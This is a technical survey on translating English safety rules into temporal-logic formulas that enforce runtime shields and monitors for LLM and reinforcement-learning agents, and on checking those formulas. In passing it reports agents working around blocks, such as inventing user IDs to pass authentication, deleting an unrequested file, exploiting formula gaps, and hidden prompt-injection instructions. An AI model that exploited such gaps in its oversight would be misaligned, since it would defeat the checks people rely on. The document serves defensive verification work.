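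One of the worked examples in GPT-4's translation prompt is also wrong. It pairs the sentence "you can't go to B if you haven't picked up A" with a formula that forbids picking up A before going to B. The formula lets a robot go to B without A and stops it from picking up A first, which is the opposite of what the sentence means. The next example, "pick up A before going to B", has the right formula. If a rulebook contained both sentences and GPT-4 copied both examples, the robot could never pick up A or go to B. The paper does not list the mistranslations, so it is unclear whether this example caused any of the failures.

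### Rules that a language model wrote for three kinds of agent

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) used AgentSpec, a language for runtime rules, to test generated rules on a wider range of agents. Each rule has a triggering event, a condition to check, and a response such as stopping the agent or asking the user. OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules and the code for their conditions, and the researchers ran them on risky scenarios that the model had not seen.

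| Agent | Generated rules | Unseen risky scenarios | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that writes and runs code | 25 | 675 | 87.26% |
| Simulated household robot | 10 | 225 | 95.56% |
| Self-driving car | 6 | 8 | 62.5% |

The paper's abstract reports a "precision" of 95.56 per cent and a "recall" of 70.96 per cent. Precision normally means the share of blocked cases that were risky, but the body of the paper defines the 95.56 per cent as the share of risky scenarios that were blocked, which is recall. The paper introduces the lower figure along with harmless counterparts to the risky tasks, such as pouring water onto a houseplant instead of a laptop.

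The two labels appear to be swapped. The rules stopped 215 of the 225 risky scenarios, and 215 is 70.96 per cent of 303. If 70.96 per cent is the precision, the rules blocked 303 cases in all, 88 of them harmless. With one harmless counterpart for each risky scenario, those 88 would be 39 per cent of the harmless tasks. This is a reconstruction, since Wang and colleagues do not publish the counts and treat the lower figure as a sign of missed risks.

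If the reconstruction is right, the household rules produced 88 false blocks and missed only 10 hazards. This reverses the usual pattern, in which translators leave something out and make the formula too permissive. The cause seems to be the wording of the English guidelines. One was "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", and o1 turned it into a ban on all pouring, including watering plants. o1 left out a limit on when the rule applies, much as VIGIL's translator did when it dropped the word "bulk". The researchers' own rule for this hazard checks what the liquid will land on, and it covers 96 of the 250 risky scenarios in the full set. If pouring is about as common among the harmless tasks, the ban could account for most of the false blocks.

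The hand-written rules did much better. With them, the household robot carried out none of the hazardous instructions, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent.

The generated rules for code were too permissive. When the examples in the prompt named certain configuration files as sensitive, the rules tended to protect only those files and let the agent delete similar ones.

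In the driving tests, hand-written rules prevented violations in all eight scenarios, while generated rules did so in five. Two of the three failures involved traffic lights. In the third, the car had to stay below 30 km/h in fog or rain, but the generated rule applied the limit only in the fast lane. A rule could also pass without being a good one. The generated rule for avoiding collisions passed, but it made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres, whereas the hand-written rule adjusted the car's following distance from ten metres.

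*AIR* (2026) tested uncorrected rules that GPT-5 wrote for agents that run code, control a robot or operate a computer. The rules worked well overall, but some fitted the examples too closely and others were too abstract to apply to a concrete case.

### Generated rules against hand-written ones

One study found no difference in results between model-written and hand-written specifications. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, a system that uses a solver to check every tool call against a specification. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote specifications from a simulated retailer's policy, and a small model, Qwen3-8B, served the customers. With either set of specifications, the agent followed the policy in every run and completed 42.11 per cent of tasks. Without them, it followed the policy in only 23 per cent of runs.

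The perfect score for following the policy is hard to interpret, for the same reason as in the safety-chip study. The paper doesn't specify whether the score was measured against the generated or the hand-written specification. If it was the generated one, the perfect score was guaranteed, because Agent-C provably blocks every call that breaks the specification it enforces. The completion rate is better evidence, since it also depends on the benchmark's own test of the result. It suggests that the generated rules, which tended to include extra checks, did not keep the agent from completing tasks. But the generated specifications were tried on ordinary customer requests, and not on the paper's tests in which users try to obtain something forbidden. Those tests would be more likely to reveal an overly permissive rule.

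Yu and colleagues compared three sets of rules on their simulated airline, with the same agent and the same enforcement.

| Rules | Number enforced | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 39.2% |
| Compiled by a model with 26 billion parameters | 10 | 47.6% |
| Compiled by a leading commercial model | 14 | 46.4% |
| Hand-written | 16 | 42.8% |

Rules raise the completion rate here because a forbidden change to a booking usually makes the task count as failed. The compiled rules look at least as good as the hand-written ones, though 50 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate difference either way. The compiled rules had passed through automatic checks that repair or reject defective ones. When Yu and colleagues switched those checks off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work at all. The table's results therefore apply to checked translations, and unchecked ones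 would do worse.

Another of their tests is close to an experiment with a planted error. The agent worked in a simulated office chat where attackers had hidden instructions in the messages. One compiled rule was meant to block actions aimed at unknown recipients, but the compiler had tied it to tools that have no "recipient" argument, so it never blocked anything on those tools. An automatic repair replaced the check with a broader one, which blocks any action whose target (a channel, person or link) the user has not named. The two sets of rules were otherwise identical.

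| Rules | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 90.5% |
| With the check that never fires | 14.3% | 57.1% |
| With the broader check | 0% | 14.3% |

The repair stopped the last 15 of 105 attacks, but it also prevented the agent from doing three quarters of the legitimate work it could do before the repair. Much of the work in an office chat involves acting on something the agent has just read, such as summarising an article that a colleague posted. The broader check cannot distinguish such work from obeying an attacker's message, because in both cases the user never named the target.

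Yu and colleagues write that AgentSpec's figures were the closest earlier measurement they knew of. None of the studies described here introduces a known mistake, such as a missing "always", into a correct formula and measures the resulting hazards and lost work.

### Agents that find another way

An agent whose action is blocked usually tries something else, and a wrong formula affects what it tries. Dantas and colleagues describe agents that invented user identifiers to get past an authentication check, or found another unsafe path after the direct one was blocked.

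Yu and colleagues recorded a case in which a false block led directly to a missed hazard. A user asked the agent to delete file 11, and the rules blocked the deletion. The agent then deleted file 1, which nobody had asked for. The rules allowed this because the user's request contained the number 1 as a list number, and the software treated it as the file's name.

These agents were improvising within a single run. An agent that learns from rewards tries its options many times and settles on the one that earns the most reward among those the shield permits, so it will find a gap in the formula if exploiting it earns more reward.

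### A learning agent with two routes

No experiment described here trains an agent behind a mistranslated formula, so the following example is a derivation with invented numbers.

A warehouse robot learns by trial and error to deliver parcels. A delivery earns 10 points, and every minute costs 1. The route through the loading yard takes two minutes, for a reward of 8, and the road around the yard takes six, for a reward of 4. If the robot has not delivered after 12 minutes, the run ends with −12. Forklifts work in the yard during half of the runs, and the robot can see whether one is there. If it drives through anyway, it has a 10 per cent chance of a collision, which does not stop the delivery. The safety rule is "never enter the yard while a forklift is working", or

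G(enter → ¬forklift).

With no shield, the robot's route depends on how many points the designer subtracts for collisions. A penalty of 100 lowers the average reward of the busy yard to 8 − 0.1 × 100 = −2, so the robot learns to take the road. Any penalty above 40 has this effect. With no penalty, the yard is always worth 8, so the robot always drives through it.

A correct shield makes the penalty unnecessary, because the robot takes the yard when the yard is clear and the road otherwise, whatever the penalty. Designers may then want to drop the penalty so that they have one less number to tune. Dropping it also fits a common argument for shields, made by Pranger and Könighofer, that a shield frees the agent to concentrate on its task instead of learning by trial and error how to avoid danger.

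If the translator leaves out "always", which is the most common mistake, the formula enter → ¬forklift applies only to the first step, when the robot is still in the depot, so the shield never blocks anything. If the translator instead leaves out "while a forklift is working", the formula becomes G ¬enter, and the shield never lets the robot into the yard. If a binding error then makes the sensor for *enter* respond to the gate on the road as well, the shield blocks both routes.

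| Shield | Penalty for a collision | Yard clear | Forklift working | Average reward before penalties | Collisions after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | any | yard | road | 6 | none |
| "Always" missing | 100 | yard | road | 6 | none |
| "Always" missing | 0 | yard | yard | 8 | 5% of runs |
| "While a forklift is working" missing | any | road | road | 4 | none |
| Both routes blocked | any | waits | waits | −12 | none |

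The dangerous combination earns the highest reward, so somebody comparing training results would mistake it for an improvement. A penalty for violations prevents this only if something other than the formula detects them. If the designer subtracts points for each violation the monitor reports, and the monitor uses the formula without "always", the monitor reports no violations and the penalty stays at zero. A penalty based on a bumper sensor that registers collisions would work.

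Learning also makes the robot use the gap more often than it would by choosing routes at random. Suppose it keeps an estimate of each route's value, starting at 0, and after every trip moves that route's estimate halfway towards the reward it received. With no penalty, one trip by each route brings the estimates to 4 for the yard and 2 for the road, so the robot prefers the yard from then on. If it still picks a route at random in one run out of ten, it drives through the busy yard in 95 per cent of the runs with a forklift, compared with 50 per cent for a robot that always chooses at random.

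The two kinds of error also differ in how quickly a correction takes effect. If the engineer restores the missing "always", the shield stops the robot from entering the busy yard on the next run, whatever the robot has learned. If the shield had wrongly closed a clear yard, the robot can take much longer to start choosing it after the correction. Suppose the designer subtracted 100 points whenever the shield blocked an action, and the robot's estimate for the clear yard has fallen to −100. After the correction, successive trips through the yard raise the estimate to −46, −19, −5.5, 1.25 and 4.6, so it exceeds the road's value of 4 only after the fifth trip. The robot tries the yard by chance in 5 per cent of runs, so it needs about 100 runs with a clear yard before it prefers that route.

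An overly strict formula can create a hazard. Suppose a third route follows a railway siding and takes seven minutes, for a reward of 3. Nobody wrote a rule about the siding, because under the correct shield the robot always has a better option. When the overly strict shield blocks both the yard and the road, the siding earns far more than waiting, and the robot learns to drive along the tracks.

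### Evidence from shielded training

Experiments support parts of this derivation. Alshiekh and colleagues stress that a shield is independent of the learning algorithm. This is an advantage when the specification is right, but nothing the agent learns can correct a wrong specification. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) makes the related point that an inaccurate shield can rule out the best safe actions, as the closed yard does in the example.

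Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether agents trained with a shield learn to avoid the hazard themselves. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents learned a version of the game Snake in which they had to avoid a rival snake. After every 10,000 training steps, the researchers tested them without a shield for 1,000 games. Agents trained with a shield were worse at avoiding violations than an agent trained without one. This included an agent that lost 100 points for every action the shield blocked. The researchers suggest that this agent may have learned from moves that could lead to a crash, while the unshielded agent learned from actual crashes.

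*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) reports a more favourable result. The researchers removed the shield during training, either all at once after 1,000 episodes or gradually. The agents still performed better than agents that had never had a shield, and with gradual removal they also committed considerably fewer violations, though not zero. Rewards in these tasks were rare, and the shield had helped the agents find them early on.

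Both studies removed a working shield. A gap in a formula is different, because the agent can encounter the hazard throughout training and may learn to avoid it if the reward reflects the harm. When the formula is vacuous, the shield never blocks anything, so the results should match those of ordinary unshielded training. Pranger and Könighofer trained an unshielded agent to cross a grid with lava on it. The agent reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

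## Checking the formula before it is enforced

A wrong formula does no harm until somebody compiles it into a shield or monitor, so a team can avoid the failures described above by checking its formulas first. A careful team starts with the tests that software can run without any information about the intended rule, because they take little effort. The remaining checks need the English sentence and usually a person who knows what its writer meant.

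### Tests on a single formula

A parser rejects a formula with a missing bracket or an operator that has nothing to apply to, but passing this test is weak evidence of a good translation. In *LTLGUARD* (2026), Andresel, Mateis and colleagues had small open models translate 70 requirements. A Mistral model with 12 billion parameters wrote valid formulas for 51.4 per cent of them and correct ones for 31.4 per cent. When the researchers added LTL's grammar to the prompt and used software that blocks ungrammatical output, the share of valid formulas rose to 85.7 per cent, but the share of correct ones fell to 27.1 per cent.

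Next, a solver tests whether the formula is non-trivial, meaning that at least one trace satisfies it and at least one violates it. No trace satisfies G(Y b), for example, so that formula forbids everything. If no trace violates a formula, a shield built from it would never act.

The tests catch more if the solver also has facts about the domain. Suppose somebody translates the backup rule as G(d → ¬e), which means only that no deletion is also an edit. Without such facts, a trace could violate this formula, so it passes. But the coding agent performs only one action per step. If the solver has that fact, no trace can violate the formula, so it fails. Hall and Eiers ran a test of this kind on their 64 dialysis requirements, with background facts such as "flow rates cannot be negative", and all 64 passed.

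A rule with a trigger also needs a test for vacuity. Hall and Eiers tested whether each trigger could ever be true given the background facts, and all 39 of their conditional requirements passed. Their test would not catch G(d → b), which forbids every deletion, because d is possible in itself and only the formula rules it out. A stricter test checks whether any trace that satisfies the formula contains a deletion. The solver finds no trace that satisfies G(d → b) ∧ F d, so the formula never permits the deletions it was meant to regulate.

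All of these tests pass when the formula is correct, even if no event in the system counts as a deletion. The solver treats d as a proposition that can be true at any step, and its input doesn't include the binding between d and events in the system.

### Tests on all the rules together

Rules can conflict even if each formula passes alone, so LTLGUARD also runs a solver on the whole set. If no trace satisfies it, the solver returns an unsatisfiable core, a small group of formulas that already conflict. Andresel and colleagues tried this on three requirements: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. The model translated them as

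G(request → F granted) ∧ G ¬granted ∧ F request,

and the solver found the conflict. When the researchers reworded the middle requirement as "no request shall be granted", the model translated it as G ¬request, which forbids requests instead of grants. The solver again reported a conflict, but this time between G ¬request and F request. An engineer who reads that core can see that no English rule bans requests, so the conflict exposes a translation error.

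With two other wordings, the model translated each requirement correctly but joined the formulas with "or". The combined formula passes a test for conflicts because every trace satisfies it. Either somebody makes a request, which satisfies F request, or nobody does, which satisfies the first formula. Only the test for non-triviality would catch this mistake.

LTLGUARD can also send a conflict back to the model for correction. This is risky when the English rules themselves conflict, as these three did, because the model can remove the conflict only by mistranslating one of them.

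The synthesis program is another test, because it fails if no shield can enforce the rules. The table shows the results of these tests on mistranslations of the backup rule, first alone and then together with the disk-full rule G(full → X d), which requires a deletion in the step after every "full" signal.

| Formula | Kind of error | Tests on the formula alone | Shield with the disk-full rule |
|---|---|---|---|
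| G(Y b) | unsatisfiable | fails | impossible |
| G(d → b) | too strict | fails the stricter vacuity test | impossible |
| G(d → Y b) | too strict | passes | impossible |
| G(d → F b) | incomparable | passes | impossible if the shield must guarantee the backup |
| ¬d U b | incomparable | passes | possible |
| d → (¬e S b) | too permissive | passes | possible |
| G(d → O b) | too permissive | passes | possible |

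The reversed rule G(d → F b) fails because the disk may stay full. If it does, the agent must delete at every step from the second onwards and has no step left for the later backup.

The two formulas that are too permissive pass every test, and the same would happen with any workable rulebook. An agent that can satisfy the correct rules can satisfy the looser set by doing the same things, so the looser formula cannot cause a conflict or make synthesis fail. The tests on the whole set of rules therefore miss the kind of error that translators seem to make most often.

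### Comparing a new formula with trusted rules

A team that already has formulas it trusts, such as formalised traffic rules, can check new formulas against them. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (Li, Tian and Zhong, 2025) describes a system called AutoSafeLTL that does this. GPT-4 turns a driving instruction into a formula, and software tests whether the trusted "base rule" allows every trace that the new formula allows. If not, the software produces a counterexample, a language model analyses it, and GPT-4 revises the formula. An instruction counted as a failure if it needed more than 25 rounds.

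Only one of the 50 initial formulas complied with the base rule. After revision, the system produced 36 formulas, all of which necessarily complied because the system outputs a formula only if it passes the test. It produced no formula for the other 14 instructions, either because tools failed or because no formula for the instruction could comply. Li and colleagues report that the outputs were 88 per cent consistent in meaning with the original instructions.

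A formula can also pass this test by being too strict. If no trace satisfies the new formula, then no trace can satisfy it and violate the base rule, so a team also has to check that the formula is satisfiable.

Li and colleagues assume that the base rules are correct. The one they used in their evaluation appears to be faulty. With shorter names, it has this form:

G((straight ∨ right) → (right → straight → left)) → G(kilometre ∧ arrive)

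A chain of arrows conventionally groups to the right. The part before the last arrow is then false only if the car, in a single step, turns right and drives straight without also turning left. This never happens on an ordinary trip, so the rule requires the last part, which says that at every step, including the first, the car is driving straight for a kilometre and arriving at its destination. An ordinary trip cannot satisfy that. The 49 initial formulas that failed may therefore have been reasonable translations, which the system then tried to revise to fit a faulty rule.

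A base rule that is too permissive causes the opposite problem. If the trusted formula for backups were G(d → O b), a new formula with the same gap would pass the check.

### Why a formula can pass and still be wrong

Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, measured how many wrong formulas pass tests for syntax, satisfiability and non-triviality. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a collection of 218,871 requirements and formulas from thirteen fields, holding out a tenth for evaluation. When an output failed a test, a repair program tried to fix it. After repair, 86.2 per cent of the outputs passed all the tests, but only 27.8 per cent were equivalent to the reference formula.

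The tests caught 28.4 per cent of the wrong outputs. This implies that 79.5 per cent of all outputs passed, which does not quite match the published figure of 86.2 per cent. On either figure, only about a third of the formulas that passed were right. Stronger models write fewer contradictions and malformed formulas, so the tests may catch an even smaller share of their errors.

Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 of the wrong formulas that had passed. In 41, an operator applied to the wrong part of the requirement, as when (p U q) → r replaces p U (q → r). Another 28 confused similar operators, such as the strong and weak until. Only 18.4 per cent of automatically repaired outputs were right, compared with 29.1 per cent of those that needed no repair. A failed test is therefore a reason to reread the requirement, even if software then repairs the formula.

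Hall and Eiers planted errors to see whether a test for conflicts would find them. They changed one of their 64 requirements at a time, for example by reversing a rule that requires an alarm when the dialysis fluid is colder than 33 °C. All 64 altered sets remained satisfiable, so the test found none of the errors. Comparing the altered formulas with the originals revealed 63 of the changes, but a team with a new translation has no correct original to compare it with.

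A better test of the formula alone would not solve the problem. G(d → O b) correctly translates "delete only if a backup was made at some point", but not "delete only if a backup was made since the last edit". A test that receives only the formula must return the same result for both rules, so it is wrong about one of them.

### Comparing several translations of one sentence

One way to check a formula against the English sentence is to translate the sentence several times and compare the results. Hall and Eiers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each requirement five times, with a setting that makes its output more varied. A solver then searched for a state that one translation allowed and another ruled out, and found one for 12 of the 64 requirements. For example, two requirements set air-detection thresholds for flows of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" millilitres a minute, and the translations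 disagreed about a flow of exactly 200.

The model then used these states to reword the 12 requirements until all five translations of each agreed. The new wording is more precise, but the model chose between the possible readings, so somebody responsible for the machine still has to confirm that each choice is right.

Repeated translations can also agree and be wrong. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, had GPT-5.2 translate instructions into signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that handles time intervals and measured quantities. The translations were wrong in 77.8 per cent of cases where repeated attempts disagreed and 37.5 per cent of cases where they agreed. GPT-5.2 was wrong 48 per cent of the time overall, so these figures imply that more than half of its errors occurred where the translations agreed. Some of those errors are debatable, because 114 instructions in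 the test collection have conflicting reference formulas.

Translations by one model can repeat the same mistake because they share the model's biases and the examples in its prompt. LTLGUARD adds solved examples to the prompt that resemble the requirement. Andresel and colleagues found that changing the formula stored with one such example changed how the model translated "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually." Five translations made with the same example would probably agree, even if the example led the model to the wrong reading. Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes, and four of the six models that Newcomb and Ochoa tested failed every attempt at the same requirement.

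### Translating the formula back into English

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes a check with three translations. A model translates an English sentence into a formula, the formula back into English, and that English into a second formula. A solver then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, at least one of the translations changed the meaning.

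Matching formulas do not prove that the first translation was correct. Suppose the backup rule is first translated as G(d → O b). The model may correctly render this formula as "delete only if a backup was made at some earlier time", and then correctly translate that sentence back as G(d → O b). The formulas match, although the original translation was wrong. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also cautions that a successful round trip is not always a reliable sign of a correct translation. In the tests by Hall and Eiers, all 64 dialysis requirements passed this check, as did 135 of 144 requirements for a drug pump. The other nine passed after one round of repair. These results show that the model translated consistently, but not that it translated correctly.

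Comparing the two English sentences can reveal the error, because "at some earlier time" plainly differs from "since the last edit". Translating a formula back into English is also easier than translating English into a formula. *claimcheck* (2026) reports that researchers noticed Codex, an early OpenAI model, translated formal mathematics into English far more reliably than the reverse.

Comparing the sentences automatically works only moderately well. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 translate formulas back into English and GPT-5.4 rate how well the result matched the instruction. In pairs of one correct and one wrong formula in signal temporal logic, the ratings identified the wrong one about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Combining the ratings with the agreement among repeated translations raised this to 71 per cent. The same combination reached 92 per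 cent with a different logic and a model trained for it, so results depend heavily on the task.

### Asking a person about single traces

Judging one run is often easier than judging a formula, which describes all possible runs. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) use this idea in their tool ARTEMIS, presented in *Automating Requirements Formalization*. A language model splits a requirement into parts and proposes several readings of each. The readings are written in a restricted English that has a fixed translation into LTL. The user first confirms that the parts cover the whole requirement.

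ARTEMIS then takes one part at a time and looks for a trace that about half of the candidate formulas allow. The user decides whether the requirement permits this trace. If it does, ARTEMIS discards every candidate that forbids the trace. If not, it discards every candidate that allows it. It repeats this until no trace separates the remaining candidates. When each answer removes half of the candidates, the user answers about log₂ n questions for n candidates, which is 3 for eight candidates and 10 for a thousand.

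Suppose a model proposes eight formulas for the backup rule. The table shows whether each formula allows the trace in question, with a dash if an earlier answer removed that formula.

| Candidate | bedb | bdde | deee |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(d → (¬e S b)) | forbids | allows | forbids |
| G(d → ((¬e S b) ∨ ¬O e)) | forbids | allows | allows |
| G(d → Y b) | forbids | forbids | – |
| G(d → b) | forbids | forbids | – |
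| G(d → O b) | allows | – | – |
| ¬d U b | allows | – | – |
| G(d → F b) | allows | – | – |
| d → (¬e S b) | allows | – | – |

The owner rejects bedb, because the agent edits after its backup and then deletes. This removes the last four candidates. The owner then accepts bdde, in which one backup covers two deletions, and rejects deee, in which the agent deletes before making any backup, which leaves only the correct formula. An owner who thought the first deletion needed no backup would accept deee and end up with the second formula, so the answers also resolve the ambiguity in the English rule.

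Mendoza and colleagues tested ARTEMIS on 218 requirements from five collections, including rules for a medical ventilator and an autopilot. It needed at most 11 traces per requirement, while LTLTalk, an earlier tool that separates candidates two at a time, needed up to 93. The average reduction in traces was smaller, a factor of 1.74. The traces were short, averaging about three steps and three variables.

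Software simulated the user in this comparison by answering the questions from an expert's formula, so every answer was consistent with that formula. A real user will sometimes be wrong, and one wrong answer can permanently rule out the correct formula. If each answer independently has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that 11 answers are all right is 57 per cent.

The correct formula may also be missing from the initial candidates. For 14.22 per cent of the requirements, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced no plausible formula in 1,000 attempts. Mendoza and colleagues added the experts' formulas to the candidates so that the comparison could include every requirement. A team with a new rule has no such formulas to add, and it cannot tell from the questions that the correct one is missing. Each trace separates the remaining candidates, so at least one remains whatever the user answers.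 If the correct formula were missing from the table, the owner's first two answers would leave only the second formula, which misses 21 hazards.

*NeuroSTAR* (2026) uses distinguishing traces as feedback to revise the candidates, which could produce a correct formula that was not on the original list. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a search that tries short traces first, which makes the questions easier to read. The shortest trace that distinguishes the correct backup formula from G(d → O b) is bed.

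### Writing test traces by hand

A team can also write traces before it sees any formula and label each one as allowed or forbidden. For the backup rule, four traces expose all seven wrong candidates in the table, as well as the unsatisfiable G(Y b). The formula should allow eeee and bdde and forbid deee and bede.

The choice of traces matters more than their number. G(d → O b) wrongly allows 7 of the 47 forbidden traces, so five forbidden traces picked at random would miss the error 43 per cent of the time. The trace bede always reveals it, because its only fault is that the backup came before the last edit. A team can write one forbidden trace for each phrase that a translator might leave out, and a few allowed traces for legitimate work. Other errors may still get through, since four traces leave the other 77 unchecked.

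Traces recorded from the real system can also test the bindings. Suppose the team has the agent use a shell command to delete a file in a test folder without making a backup. If the monitor raises no alarm even though its formula is correct, the binding for d probably does not cover that command.

### Review by experts

Expert checking clearly helped in the household-robot tests of the safety chip, but reviewers can miss serious errors. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, to judge specifications for a game of capture the flag. Participants decided whether every plan that satisfied a specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could satisfy it. On average, they were right 45 per cent of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, meaning that every plan that satisfied them would win, so always answering "valid" would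 have scored about 50 per cent.

Participants usually recognized valid specifications, but more often than not they misjudged those that allowed losing plans. A safety formula that is too permissive has the same fault, so this bias would lead reviewers to approve formulas that miss hazards. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

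The participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. A reviewer who reads a back-translation may therefore feel more comfortable without catching more errors. All the participants were new to the task, and engineers reviewing rules from their own field may do better. Siu and colleagues suggest letting reviewers choose between several specifications and showing them example runs, which is close to what ARTEMIS does.

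### Withholding doubtful translations

Experts have limited time, so a team may want them to review only the doubtful translations. Conformal methods use examples with known answers to select these translations. Wang and colleagues give each translation a doubt score based on its back-translation and the agreement among repeated translations. Their system accepts a formula if its score is at or below a threshold and withholds it otherwise.

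To set the threshold, they take n examples with known correct formulas and choose the highest value for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where k is the number of wrong translations that the threshold would accept, and α is the tolerated risk. With 200 examples and α = 0.1, the threshold may accept at most 19 wrong translations. The chance that the system accepts a wrong formula for a new instruction is then at most 10 per cent on average, provided that new instructions resemble the examples.

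This limit is a percentage of all instructions, including those that the system withholds. With the limit at 10 per cent, the system accepted 34.7 per cent of the signal temporal logic instructions, so up to 29 per cent of the accepted formulas could be wrong without breaking the limit. For LTL, where GPT-5.2 was wrong 50 to 65 per cent of the time, no threshold met the 10 per cent limit, so the system withheld every formula.

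Ordinary conformal prediction produces a set of answers that probably includes the correct one, whereas a shield needs a single formula. When Wang and colleagues used its threshold to accept or withhold formulas in signal temporal logic, the share of accepted errors exceeded the limit in 13 of 18 tests. With their own method, accepted errors reached 15.1 per cent, against a limit of 10, when instructions differed in difficulty from the examples.

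*ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) describes a translation method that builds the formula by answering a series of questions. If the first model is too uncertain about an answer, the method consults a second model and then, if necessary, the user.

### How errors add up

If a rulebook has ten rules and each translation has a 0.95 probability of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If tests on the formula alone catch 28.4 per cent of the errors, as in *NeuroNL2LTL*, and the team corrects every error caught, the chance rises only to 69 per cent. To raise it to 95 per cent, the tests would have to catch about nine errors in ten.

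Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because one translator may misread the same phrase wherever it occurs. In the extreme case, all ten rules are right 95 per cent of the time and all ten are wrong the other 5 per cent. The average number of wrong rules is still 0.5, the same as with independent errors. Because errors can cluster in this way, a reviewer who finds one mistranslated "since" should check every other rule that contains the word.

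## Reading blocks, silence and compliance reports in operation

Some wrong formulas pass every check before deployment, and a team can then find them only by observing what the running system does. The number of violations, the figure managers are most likely to ask for, is almost useless for finding them.

### Why a shield reports zero violations

A working shield blocks every action that would violate its formula, so its log never contains a violation. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) states that a blocked action does not count as a violation, because it never ran. In 15 trials of a multi-agent system that analyses drug safety, agents with the policy only in their prompts accessed a government database without authorisation 40 times, while agents behind the enforcement system never did. That zero shows that the blocking worked, but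 a team that counts violations against the policy it enforces will also get zero if the policy is wrong.

Suppose the coding agent's shield uses G(d → O b), which accepts a backup made at any earlier time, but the owner requires one made after the last edit. The harmful run bede then produces this log.

| Step | Action | Shield's log | Owner's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | backs up the folder | allowed | allowed |
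| 2 | rewrites the budget file | allowed | allowed |
| 3 | deletes the budget file | allowed, earlier backup found | forbidden, no backup since the edit |
| 4 | edits another file | allowed | allowed |
| Whole run | | 0 blocks, 0 violations, compliant | 1 violation |

The new budget is gone, and the backup holds only the old one. Every line of the log is true of the formula.

A zero count is certain whether the formula is right or wrong, so by Bayes' rule it should not change anyone's confidence in the translation. A team that was 80 per cent sure of its formula on the first day should still be 80 per cent sure after a year of zero counts.

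A monitor that only watches can report violations, so its silence is evidence about its formula, and sometimes evidence against it. Suppose the team is 80 per cent sure that its formula is right, and the only alternative is a vacuous one. The team knows from reading old runs that the agent breaks the rule about once in 20 runs. A correct monitor would stay silent through 20 runs with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, while a vacuous one would always stay silent. After 20 silent runs, the team's confidence should fall to (0.8 × 0.36)/(0.8 × 0.36 + 0.2), or 59 per cent. The same reasoning applies to a shield that never blocks anything.

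Published scores can be circular in the same way. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) present monitors in which a language model decides which propositions are true and LTL handles the reasoning about time. They score each monitor against verdicts computed from the same formulas with perfect labels. This measures labelling errors well, but a mistranslated formula would not lower the score.

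### Signs that depend on the translation

A more useful log counts how often each rule's trigger occurs, separately from how often the rule blocks something. For the backup rule, the trigger is a deletion.

| Deletions counted | Deletions blocked | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | the agent deleted nothing, or the binding for d misses its deletions |
| many | none | the agent always backs up, or the formula accepts too much as a backup |
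| many | nearly all | the agent never backs up, or the formula or a binding is too strict |

Each row has both a harmless and a worrying possible explanation, so the team needs a count from a source other than the monitor. If the monitor recorded no deletions in a month when 200 files disappeared from the file system, the binding is wrong.

Rules that never fire in testing deserve the same suspicion. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) monitored a simulated agent that plans medical evacuations. Two of their clauses, which require clearance and authority before a launch, never reported a violation. The researchers explain that this was correct, because no test attack left out a clearance. The attacks therefore did not test whether those two clauses could detect a violation.

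Reviewers can also look at what each rule blocked. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) did this for five hand-written checks on a simulated airline's customer-service agent. They counted a block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution did not make the blocked call.

| What the check is meant to stop | Blocks | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling a booking that is not eligible | 161 | 161 | 100% |
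| Changing a record the agent has not read | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Charging wrongly for bags or removing them | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Forbidden changes to basic economy bookings | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% |

Overall, the checks were right in 257 of 320 cases (80 per cent), but the baggage check was wrong in 40 of 42. A team should therefore keep these figures separately for each rule. Task success is a weaker guide to whether a check is correct, since removing the passenger check, which was right every time, raised the agent's success rate by 4 percentage points. This may have been chance, or the agent may often fail to recover after a block.

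Reviewers need to judge a block by whether the English rule forbids the action, even if the action is harmless. Deleting a worthless file without a backup does no harm, but the owner's rule forbids it, so the block is correct. Most alerts also look needless because real attacks are rare. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test in which generic monitoring rules flagged 71.8 per cent of one set of attacks and 29.3 per cent of harmless runs. At those rates, if one run in a hundred were an attack, about 2.4 per cent of the flagged runs would be attacks.

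Reviewing blocked actions can reveal false blocks but not missed hazards. *VIGIL* points out that a monitor can hide either kind of error by making more of the other, since a monitor that flags nothing never raises a false alarm. To find missed hazards, a team must also read a random sample of the runs the shield allowed.

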